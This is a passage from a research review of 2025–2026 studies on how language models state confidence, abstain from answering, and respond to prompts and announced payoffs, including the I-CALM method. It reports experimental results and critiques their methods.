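However, the abstentions were not very selective. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of all questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, so its false-answer rate fell only from 36% to 31%. Assuming it would otherwise have repeated its first-phase results, it withheld 63% of its errors but also 53% of its correct answers, for an abstention quality J of about 0.10. A model can base its abstentions on its confidence and still choose the wrong questions to skip, if its confidence only weakly predicts whether it is correct.

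The third phase used steering, which requires access to activations, so Kumaran and colleagues switched to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose parameters are public. They built the steering vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases and applied it to 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between the answers and the abstention option, and about a quarter from a change in how confidence translated into abstaining.

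This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high-confidence cases by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the vector already contained a tendency to abstain. It is therefore unsurprising that adding the vector moved probability to or from the abstention option.

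In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the points that matched their confidence. GPT-4o abstained too readily. When its rescaled probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. With the original wording, Gemma's abstention rate hardly changed until the threshold was very high. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold, so Gemma's result shows what it can do with a well-chosen prompt.

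A probe of Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the 0.62 from answer probabilities. On these questions, Gemma's activations do not seem to have held much information about its errors that it failed to use.

### Where stated confidence comes from

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model might work out a figure on the spot or retrieve an assessment it made earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) tested which it does, mainly using Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If those activations already determine the rating,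 the model must have assessed the answer before it read the request.

Several interventions pointed that way:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating. Steering at the very next token did nothing.
- The researchers blanked out the answer, which drove the rating to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence.
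- When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- With a short version of the prompt, they cut the connection between the line break and the point where the model gives its rating. This changed about 21% of the ratings. Cutting that point off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control.

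All the effects were partial. With the longer prompt, the last intervention at the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information reached the rating through the text in between. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for most of the tests, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. But the models had to give the rating itself without reasoning, so the experiments provide little evidence about prompts that ask a model to think about its uncertainty first.

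The stored assessment is more than a copy of the answer probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign of a richer evaluation of the answer. However, stated confidence was no more accurate than the average probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

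A follow-up by the lead author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that the extra content may be the model's commitment to its answer. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models without reasoning and two sets of questions, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness in nearly every case. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for rescaled answer probabilities.

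That pattern could also arise if the models abstain whenever a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness falls below some level. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model would commit to an answer, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. This suggests that "90% confident" is a better guide to whether the model will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is right. In four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and GPT-oss-120B, stated confidence also tracked commitment more closely than correctness.

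### The gap between internal and stated confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared stated confidence with internal signals in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model reported near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The spread of its probabilities over the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701. Probes of its activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token they read, so the activations contained more information about correctness than the stated confidence did.

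Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power.

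If this is right, the model's stated confidence comes largely from a different place than its information about its accuracy. Kumaran's follow-up also found nearly perpendicular directions for correctness and for the decision to commit in Gemma models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. Stated confidence can still be useful when the directions are nearly perpendicular. The two sets of directions in Miao and Ungar's study still yielded correlations of up to 0.40. The geometry also depends on the method, and the cosine rose to 0.26 when they compared average activations instead of training probes.

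With that second method, it fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and recommend asking for confidence in a separate step. The name is doubtful because their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned. The reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

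They then used steering to push the model's stated confidence on each problem towards the probe's estimate of the chance of success. On a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare confidence averaged over 50 ratings with accuracy over 50 attempts, so a single rating would be noisier. The method also needs a probe trained on marked answers, and the steered model in effect repeats the probe's estimate. The results show that the activations contain usable information, but not that a prompt could make the model report it.

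Research on how models word their answers makes the same distinction. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes "faithful calibration", a match between how decisively a model phrases its claims and its internal confidence in them. A response's score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, whether or not the claims are true.

### What a framework could gain

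A framework could therefore improve a model's answers about its own reliability without adding any knowledge. On trivia questions, the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B has an AUROC of 0.55, while probes reach 0.8. Its stated confidence could improve towards that level while its answers stay the same. Some researchers, including Cacioli, try to achieve this by fine-tuning.

It is unclear how much room for improvement exists in the strongest current models. The probing and steering experiments of 2026 used models of 4 to 31 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of most leading commercial systems. The questions had short answers that a program could mark, and many were multiple-choice. A long essay has no single right answer for a probe to predict, and its claims may differ widely in reliability.

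How much better reporting can help also depends on the questions. For Gemma 3 27B on the multiple-choice SimpleQA questions, a probe reading the activations before the answer reached only 0.59. If a model's activations contain so little information about its errors, better reporting can still match its average confidence to its accuracy, but the user won't be able to tell which answers to doubt. To identify those, the model needs new information, such as a source to check.

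## Prompt experiments: asking a model to reason about its own uncertainty

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get better confidence figures from a model. It requires no training and no access to activations, so researchers can try it on commercial systems.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, according to Xu, Zhu and Gao's *DirEAG* (2026). But Xiong, Hu and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) that models remained overconfident when asked explicitly about their uncertainty. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues cite that paper among broad evaluations in which prompts had large effects but no format was best everywhere.

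### The main formats

Most experiments use a version of one of five formats. The first three samples below are templates from *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the last two are illustrations.

- Bare request: the model gives an answer and a figure together. "Provide an answer and the confidence in your answer between 0 and 100."
- Several candidates, or top-K: the model lists its K best guesses with a probability for each, which makes it consider alternatives before settling on a figure. "Give K best guesses and your confidence in each guess."
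- Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought: the model works through the question before it gives an answer and a figure. "Analyze step by step and provide an answer and confidence." A multi-step version also asks for a figure at every step.
- Second pass: the model, or a fresh copy of it, receives the first answer and criticises it before giving a new figure. Such a prompt might read, "Find any flaws in this solution, then say how likely the answer is to be right."
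- Metacognitive prompt: a standing instruction tells the model to monitor its own certainty and put it into words. It might read, "Notice how sure you are of each claim, and word it accordingly."

### Rewording the request

Mei and colleagues compared the bare request with the top-K, step-by-step and multi-step prompts on four reasoning models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The questions came from SimpleQA and four multiple-choice sets, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, none of the special prompts clearly beat the bare request in calibration or accuracy. The models typically reported confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers.

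Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for questions about medical images in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. They tested eight open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, and all were overconfident. They compared prompts on the three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all. Most of the other variants, which included a warning about penalties and a separate request for the confidence figure, did no better than the bare request and often did worse. Top-K was a partial exception, lowering the ECE on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.356.

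Platt scaling, a simple correction, worked far better. It uses marked answers to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into an estimated chance of being right. It reduced the ECE to 0.042 on open-ended questions, and from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answer options. The curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it leaves discrimination unchanged. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, the AUROC was 0.710 before and after. Much of the error was therefore a general tendency to overstate confidence, which developers can correct afterwards if they have marked answers from similar questions.

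Byun and colleagues had to add information to improve the AUROC as well. They sampled answers to the original image and to a slightly altered copy, and scored how likely the answer was to be a hallucination. Combining this score with stated confidence raised the AUROC on open-ended questions by about ten percentage points on average.

Asking for several candidate answers can also make the answers worse. Xu and colleagues tested this format on mathematics problems with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76% to 59% and raised its ECE from 0.215 to 0.302. Qwen's AUROC still rose from 0.71 to 0.86, meaning that its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 53% to 7%. The models probably listed five guesses without working through the problems properly. But on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word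 problems, the same format raised Qwen's accuracy from 78% to 83% and lowered its ECE from 0.192 to 0.143.

Rewording a request for confidence can change the confidence a model reports, even when the meaning stays the same. Meyer and colleagues held fixed the answers that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash had given to 99 TriviaQA questions, then asked for confidence in different ways. One version asked for the chance that the answer was wrong instead of right. Reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers. A small difference between two prompt formats may therefore be due to their particular wording.

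In the same experiment, a simple request produced AUROCs of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, which leaves little room for a more elaborate prompt to improve them. These estimates are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors, respectively. They also depend on careful marking, because the automatic marking had counted several correct answers as wrong, and a confident correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

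### Reasoning about the question

Long reasoning about the question itself has produced better results than prompts that specifically ask for confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four base models, all of about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice tests. They prompted every model to reason first about the question and then about its confidence, and finally to choose one of ten confidence ranges.

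In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The three exceptions were in AUROC, on multiple-choice questions. More knowledge cannot explain all of this, because on NonambigQA the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

One of the six comparisons is doubtful because the published figures for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical on every measure to those for QwQ, a different model. This may be a copying error. Qwen3 would otherwise provide the cleanest comparison, because it can answer with or without long reasoning using the same parameters.

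Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives, checks itself and backtracks. To test this, they removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Reasoning the model was given | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
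| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original, except when all the reasoning was removed. Removing the passage about confidence made little difference, so the gain did not come mainly from the model's explicit reflection on its own certainty. Removing alternatives and backtracking made the ECE about as bad as with no reasoning, though the AUROC was still better than with no reasoning.

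In this test, GPT-4.1 edited the reasoning to keep only the steps that supported the final answer, and a one-sided argument could well make any model more confident. The experiment shows that the model's reported confidence depends on the doubts written into the reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that exploring alternatives gives the model new information about whether it is right.

The more practical test used prompting alone. Yoon and colleagues showed three non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking on TriviaQA questions that were not in the test.

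| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.709 → 0.709 | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4-32B, TriviaQA | 0.783 → 0.800 | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.728 → 0.708 | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, NonambigQA | 0.511 → 0.481 | 0.309 → 0.269 | 0.658 → 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B, NonambigQA | 0.596 → 0.622 | 0.338 → 0.126 | 0.573 → 0.715 |
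| EXAONE-3.5-32B, NonambigQA | 0.519 → 0.500 | 0.326 → 0.279 | 0.670 → 0.759 |

Both ECE and AUROC improved in all six cases, while accuracy rose in two, fell in three and stayed the same in one. This is the best evidence here that a prompt can improve a model's judgment of its answers without adding knowledge. But both tests consist of short factual questions, so it is unclear whether the same examples would help with other tasks.

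### Why the studies disagree

Yoon and colleagues conclude that reasoning models express their confidence better than non-reasoning models do, while Mei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are overconfident. These findings are compatible because Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models and judged them against perfect calibration. The models in the first study also fell short of that standard, since R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated confidence below 55%.

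The difference in models also explains much of the conflict over prompts. Reasoning models already think step by step, so it isn't surprising that Mei and colleagues saw no gain from telling them to. The medical models were not reasoning models, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning did little for their calibration either. The same was true of the non-reasoning models in Yoon and colleagues' study. When the researchers cut off the reasoning at different points and asked for a confidence figure, these models' calibration showed no steady improvement as the reasoning went on. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before the reasoning began.

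Examples of slow thinking might still help the medical models, but the models that gained from them were about four times as large, and Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grows with size.

The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. Mei and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini small, medium and large reasoning budgets. On GPQA, going from the smallest budget to the largest raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%, though some of the drop in ECE probably comes from the higher accuracy alone. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more. Longer reasoning also made both models more confident in their wrong answers. On questions that a model got wrong at every budget, average stated confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

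In the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, calibration generally improved as they reasoned. But forcing a model to continue after it had finished, by appending the word "Wait", didn't reliably improve calibration further. Reasoning probably helps while it produces alternatives that the model can check. On a SimpleQA question about a fact the model doesn't have, more reasoning may only produce more arguments for the same guess.

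### Why the measure of confidence matters

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared several measures in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One was the probability of the answer's tokens. Another, much like P(True), was the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. They also sampled ten answers and measured agreement with the most common one.

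They scored each measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, so their main results concern discrimination, not calibration. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows the effect of a step-by-step prompt on Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Questions | Answer probability | Probability of "yes" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
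| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert subjects) | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Reasoning made answer probability a worse guide to whether an answer was right on all four datasets, even though the model got more answers right on MMMU-Pro and MathVista. It made agreement a better guide on three of the four, but a worse one on pet breeds, where reasoning also lowered accuracy.

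Welch and colleagues attribute the decline in answer probability to what the model has already written. Once the reasoning has concluded that a line is three inches long, the model is almost certain to write "3" next, whether or not that length is correct. The probability then reflects how well the answer follows from the reasoning.

To test this, they took 3,900 OK-VQA answers that also appeared in the model's reasoning, masked every mention of the answer there, and recomputed each answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. Adding reasoning may therefore make token probabilities less useful for deciding which answers to withhold, even if it improves accuracy.

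Agreement between samples avoids this problem because each sample can reach a different conclusion, but it fails when every sample repeats the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues found it the weakest of their measures on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. All three extra samples repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. On GSM8K, Xu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B from agreement among five samples, against 0.71 from a bare request. The type of question probably accounts for much of the difference. Calculation errors tend to vary from one attempt to the next, whereas a model repeats a false belief about a boxer each time. The number of samples matters too, since three can give only four levels of agreement.

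Welch and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason, and its probability of "yes" was a worse guide than the ordinary model's on all four sets. On MathVista, the score fell from 0.473 to 0.291. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite for the confidence that reasoning models state. The results may differ because of the images, or because a model reasons before stating its confidence but does not reason its way to a probability of "yes" and write it out. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that token probabilities and stated confidence often diverge in models that handle images, so a result for one measure may not hold for the other.

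### A second, critical pass

Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which a fresh copy of the model received the first answer with its reasoning and gave a new confidence figure. It could not change the answer, so accuracy stayed fixed and any change in calibration came from the confidence figures. They tested three prompts. The mildest asked the model to reason about the uncertainty, the next told it to find flaws, and the harshest did the same but hid the earlier confidence figure.

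On average across three models and three difficult question sets, the mildest version slightly raised the ECE and the two critical versions lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse, particularly on SimpleQA and StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps. The share of its confidence figures between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that undisclosed details of Claude's implementation may be the cause. Claude also had the best calibration to begin with, so it had less overconfidence to correct.

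Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error, which an overconfident model can reduce by lowering all its confidence scores. Their results therefore don't show whether the critic found real flaws or just became more pessimistic. On StrategyQA, where the models did better than on SimpleQA, the harshest prompt raised the average ECE, as one would expect if part of its effect was to make the models less confident in general. A rise in AUROC would be better evidence that the criticism helped.

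### Metacognitive prompts

The most ambitious prompts try to teach a model to monitor its certainty as it writes. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measures success by faithful calibration, again scored as 1 minus the average gap between the certainty expressed in the wording and the model's confidence. Another model rates how certain the wording sounds. The paper estimates confidence by sampling 20 more responses and calculating how far they support each claim. The final score weights every level of confidence equally.

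When not told to express uncertainty, 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten sets of questions, because they tended to word answers as certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. Using the best of several simple prompts for each set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the prompts hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues then tested 12 more elaborate strategies on five models. Step-by-step instructions and worked examples with reasoning gave the largest gains, up to about 0.08. Having the model revise its first response helped GPT-4o-mini but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.58 to 0.53.

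A prompt can raise these scores just by making a model hedge more, even if the model's wording still has nothing to do with its confidence. Suppose a model makes one claim per answer, with its confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it words every claim as certain, the average gap between wording and confidence is 1/2 and the score is 0.5. If it words every claim as fifty-fifty, the average gap is 1/4 and the score is 0.75. Extra hedging probably accounts for a good part of the gains from simple prompts, since models' average decisiveness was only weakly correlated with their average confidence across combinations of question set and prompt. The rank correlation was below 0.25 in 14 of the 16 models.

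MetaFaith uses a master prompt to make one model write instructions based on human metacognition, the ability to observe and regulate one's own thinking. The model that answers then receives these as standing instructions. In tests on 14 models, scores improved by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting responses in 83% of comparisons. A 61% gain from a starting score of 0.5 would give about 0.8, which a model that hedges every answer equally cannot reach. So in the best cases the prompts probably did make wording follow confidence, but smaller gains could still come from hedging more.

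A false claim earns a perfect faithfulness score if the model repeats it in all 20 samples and states it as certain. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between this score and ECE. They also tried a prompt designed for ordinary calibration, which has the model recall facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21. Metacognitive prompts may make a model more honest about its confidence, but the evidence for MetaFaith doesn't show that this confidence matches its accuracy.

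### Abstention after reasoning training

A model that states its confidence accurately may still answer questions it should decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in 20 leading models of the time, using 20 sets of questions. Some questions have no known answer, omit necessary information, rest on a false premise, call for subjective interpretation or depend on outdated information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train such models explicitly.

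This doesn't contradict the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found, because their questions all had answers. Suppose a problem asks how far a car travelled and gives its speed but not how long it drove. A reasoning model might assume two hours and multiply correctly. It could rightly be confident in every step after the assumption, and the answer would still be worthless. The 24% figure concerns how often models notice a defective question and say so, which is a different skill from knowing whether they remember a fact. A lower rate of abstention also doesn't by itself show that models were worse at choosing which questions to decline, since they may also have declined fewer questions they could answer.

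*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but don't say so or abstain from answering. If so, they mainly need to act on information they already have, and asking them for a more accurate confidence figure won't necessarily make them do that.

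## Prompt experiments: stating honesty principles and the cost of a wrong answer

Some prompts are meant to change whether a model answers, as well as the confidence it reports. I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues, does this by announcing payoffs and stating principles of honest assertion.

### What the I-CALM prompt contains

The prompt has three parts:

- Stated confidence: the model gives a probability between 0 and 1 with each answer.
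- Announced payoffs: in the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4.
- Five principles: tell the truth, treat all topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for one's words, and honour reason, clarity and understanding.

A model with probability q of being right expects q − (1 − q) points from answering and 0.4 from abstaining. Answering therefore pays only if

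$$2q - 1 > 0.4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.7.$$

This is the confidence-target rule with a target of 70%, but the prompt doesn't state that figure, so the model has to work it out. The prompt also tells the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know. That is a looser standard, since someone who is 60% sure of a date would be unlikely to say they truly don't know it.

When the model abstains, it also gives its best guess and its confidence in that guess in the same response. Because it can still offer an answer, it may be more likely to abstain than it would be in ordinary use. The response must begin with "Answer:", and the confidence figure comes afterwards, so the model answers or abstains before it writes the figure.

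### Results on PopQA

Zong and colleagues tested the prompt on the 14,267 questions of PopQA with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. (Their appendix lists GPT-5 mini under an identifier for GPT-5.5 without explanation, so it is not certain which model they used.)

The researchers compared I-CALM with four simpler methods. One prompt contains only the question, and another also permits the model to say "I don't know". In confidence thresholding, the model gives a confidence figure, but the prompt includes no payoffs or principles. The researchers then rank the answers by confidence and keep as many of the top ones as the model gave under I-CALM. Token-probability thresholding instead ranks answers by the average probability of their tokens. The researchers could use it only on Llama because they lacked the other two models' token probabilities. ECE in the table covers all answers,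 including the guesses after abstentions.

| Model | Method | Coverage | False-answer rate | J | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 0.970 | 0.533 | 0.044 | n/a |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 0.290 | 0.220 | 0.345 | n/a |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence thresholding | 0.564 | 0.323 | 0.482 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 0.564 | 0.355 | 0.444 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 0.999 | 0.444 | 0.000 | n/a |
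| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 0.704 | 0.325 | 0.306 | n/a |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence thresholding | 0.706 | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 0.706 | 0.322 | 0.380 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 0.963 | 0.683 | 0.048 | n/a |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0.002 | 0.121 | 0.006 | n/a |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence thresholding | 0.447 | 0.571 | 0.275 | 0.533 |
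| Llama 3 8B | Token-probability thresholding | 0.447 | 0.605 | 0.148 | 0.443 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 0.447 | 0.515 | 0.490 | 0.446 |

The paper's main result is that I-CALM improves abstention quality, J, by 28.7% over confidence thresholding at equal coverage. This is an average across three models: J fell by about 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. Most of the gain therefore comes from Llama, the weakest model. Llama's stated confidence was nearly useless for thresholding, because it averaged about 99% on the answers that thresholding kept, even though 57% of them were wrong. Its decisions to abstain under I-CALM were much more informative than its stated confidence. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was more useful, and applying a cutoff to it would have worked slightly better than I-CALM.

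On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of 1,000 questions, J was higher with I-CALM than with thresholding for Llama (0.273 vs. 0.061) and slightly higher for Gemini (0.092 vs. 0.084), but lower for GPT-5 mini (0.108 vs. 0.225). Better abstention is of limited use to a model that can answer few of the questions correctly. Even with I-CALM, 91% of the answers Llama gave were wrong.

I-CALM did not make the models more knowledgeable. The PopQA figures imply that, counting guesses made after "I don't know", each model answered one to three percentage points fewer questions correctly with I-CALM than with the plain confidence request. Models may make these guesses carelessly, and bad guesses make abstentions look better chosen than they were. If careless guessing caused the entire fall in accuracy, correcting for it would lower Llama's J from 0.49 to about 0.39 and Gemini's from 0.38 to about 0.35.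 Both would still be higher than with thresholding, though Gemini's only slightly.

### The plain "I don't know" instruction

Allowing the models to say "I don't know" affected the three very differently. Gemini still answered 70% of the questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%. Llama answered almost none, although it gets roughly 30% right when the prompt just asks for an answer. The instruction doesn't specify how unsure a model should be before it declines, and each model seems to have applied a different standard. A developer who tested the instruction only on Gemini would not see that it makes Llama decline almost every question.

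Under I-CALM's payoffs, however, GPT-5 mini did better with the plain instruction than with I-CALM. The coverage and false-answer rates in the table imply that it averaged 0.45 points per question with the plain instruction and 0.34 with I-CALM. Answering "I don't know" to every question would score 0.40. With I-CALM, Gemini would average 0.37 and Llama 0.21, so all three models would have scored higher by declining every question.

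### Whether models weigh the stakes

Removing the announced payoffs from the I-CALM prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 0.56 to 0.76 and lowered J from 0.44 to 0.33. ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which suggests that the payoffs had also led the model to report lower confidence.

It is less clear that the model weighs one payoff against another. If a right answer earns α, a wrong answer loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering pays only when

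$$q > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The table compares this threshold with what GPT-5 mini did under prompts that stated payoffs but no principles. The coverage figures marked "about" follow from the other published results.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +0.2 | 20% | 0.767 | 0.449 |
| +1 | 0 | +0.8 | 80% | 0.737 | 0.435 |
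| +1 | −1 | not stated | 50% | 0.848 | 0.486 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 0.689 | 0.418 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 0.648 | 0.400 |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 0.75 | 0.445 |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 0.694 | 0.425 |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | about 0.43 | 0.285 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 80% lowered coverage by only three percentage points. With a penalty of 100, the model should have answered only when it was almost certain, but it answered as many questions as with a penalty of 1. At the higher penalty, it would have lost about 29 points per question on average, while a program that always abstained would have gained 0.4.

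The model reacted much more to a reward of 40 for abstaining. No answer could earn more than 1 point, so the best policy was never to answer, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions. The large penalty had little effect, although it too should have made the model abstain on almost every question. GPT-5 mini apparently responds to a reward for "I don't know" by saying it more often, without working out when abstaining would score higher.

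Zong and colleagues also multiplied all three payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000. The model's behaviour changed little, and they conclude that it responds to relative rather than absolute payoffs. Scaling leaves the threshold at 70%, so a model that weighed the payoffs correctly would not change its behaviour. But neither would a model that made little use of the numbers, and the test with a penalty of 100 supports this second explanation.

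Earlier payoff studies seem to have found something similar. According to Zong and colleagues, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models often fail to adjust how often they abstain, even when the penalty for a wrong answer varies greatly. That study and *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept the payoff for abstaining at zero, so neither could measure how strongly models respond to a reward for abstaining. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA also abstained too little when errors carried larger penalties.

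The set-up may have made the task unnecessarily hard. GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning effort, and the required format prevented it from calculating a threshold in writing before it answered. A model that first calculated the confidence it needed, such as 99.4%, might follow the payoffs better, but it would still need a reliable estimate of its own chance of being right.

### What the confidence request and the principles add

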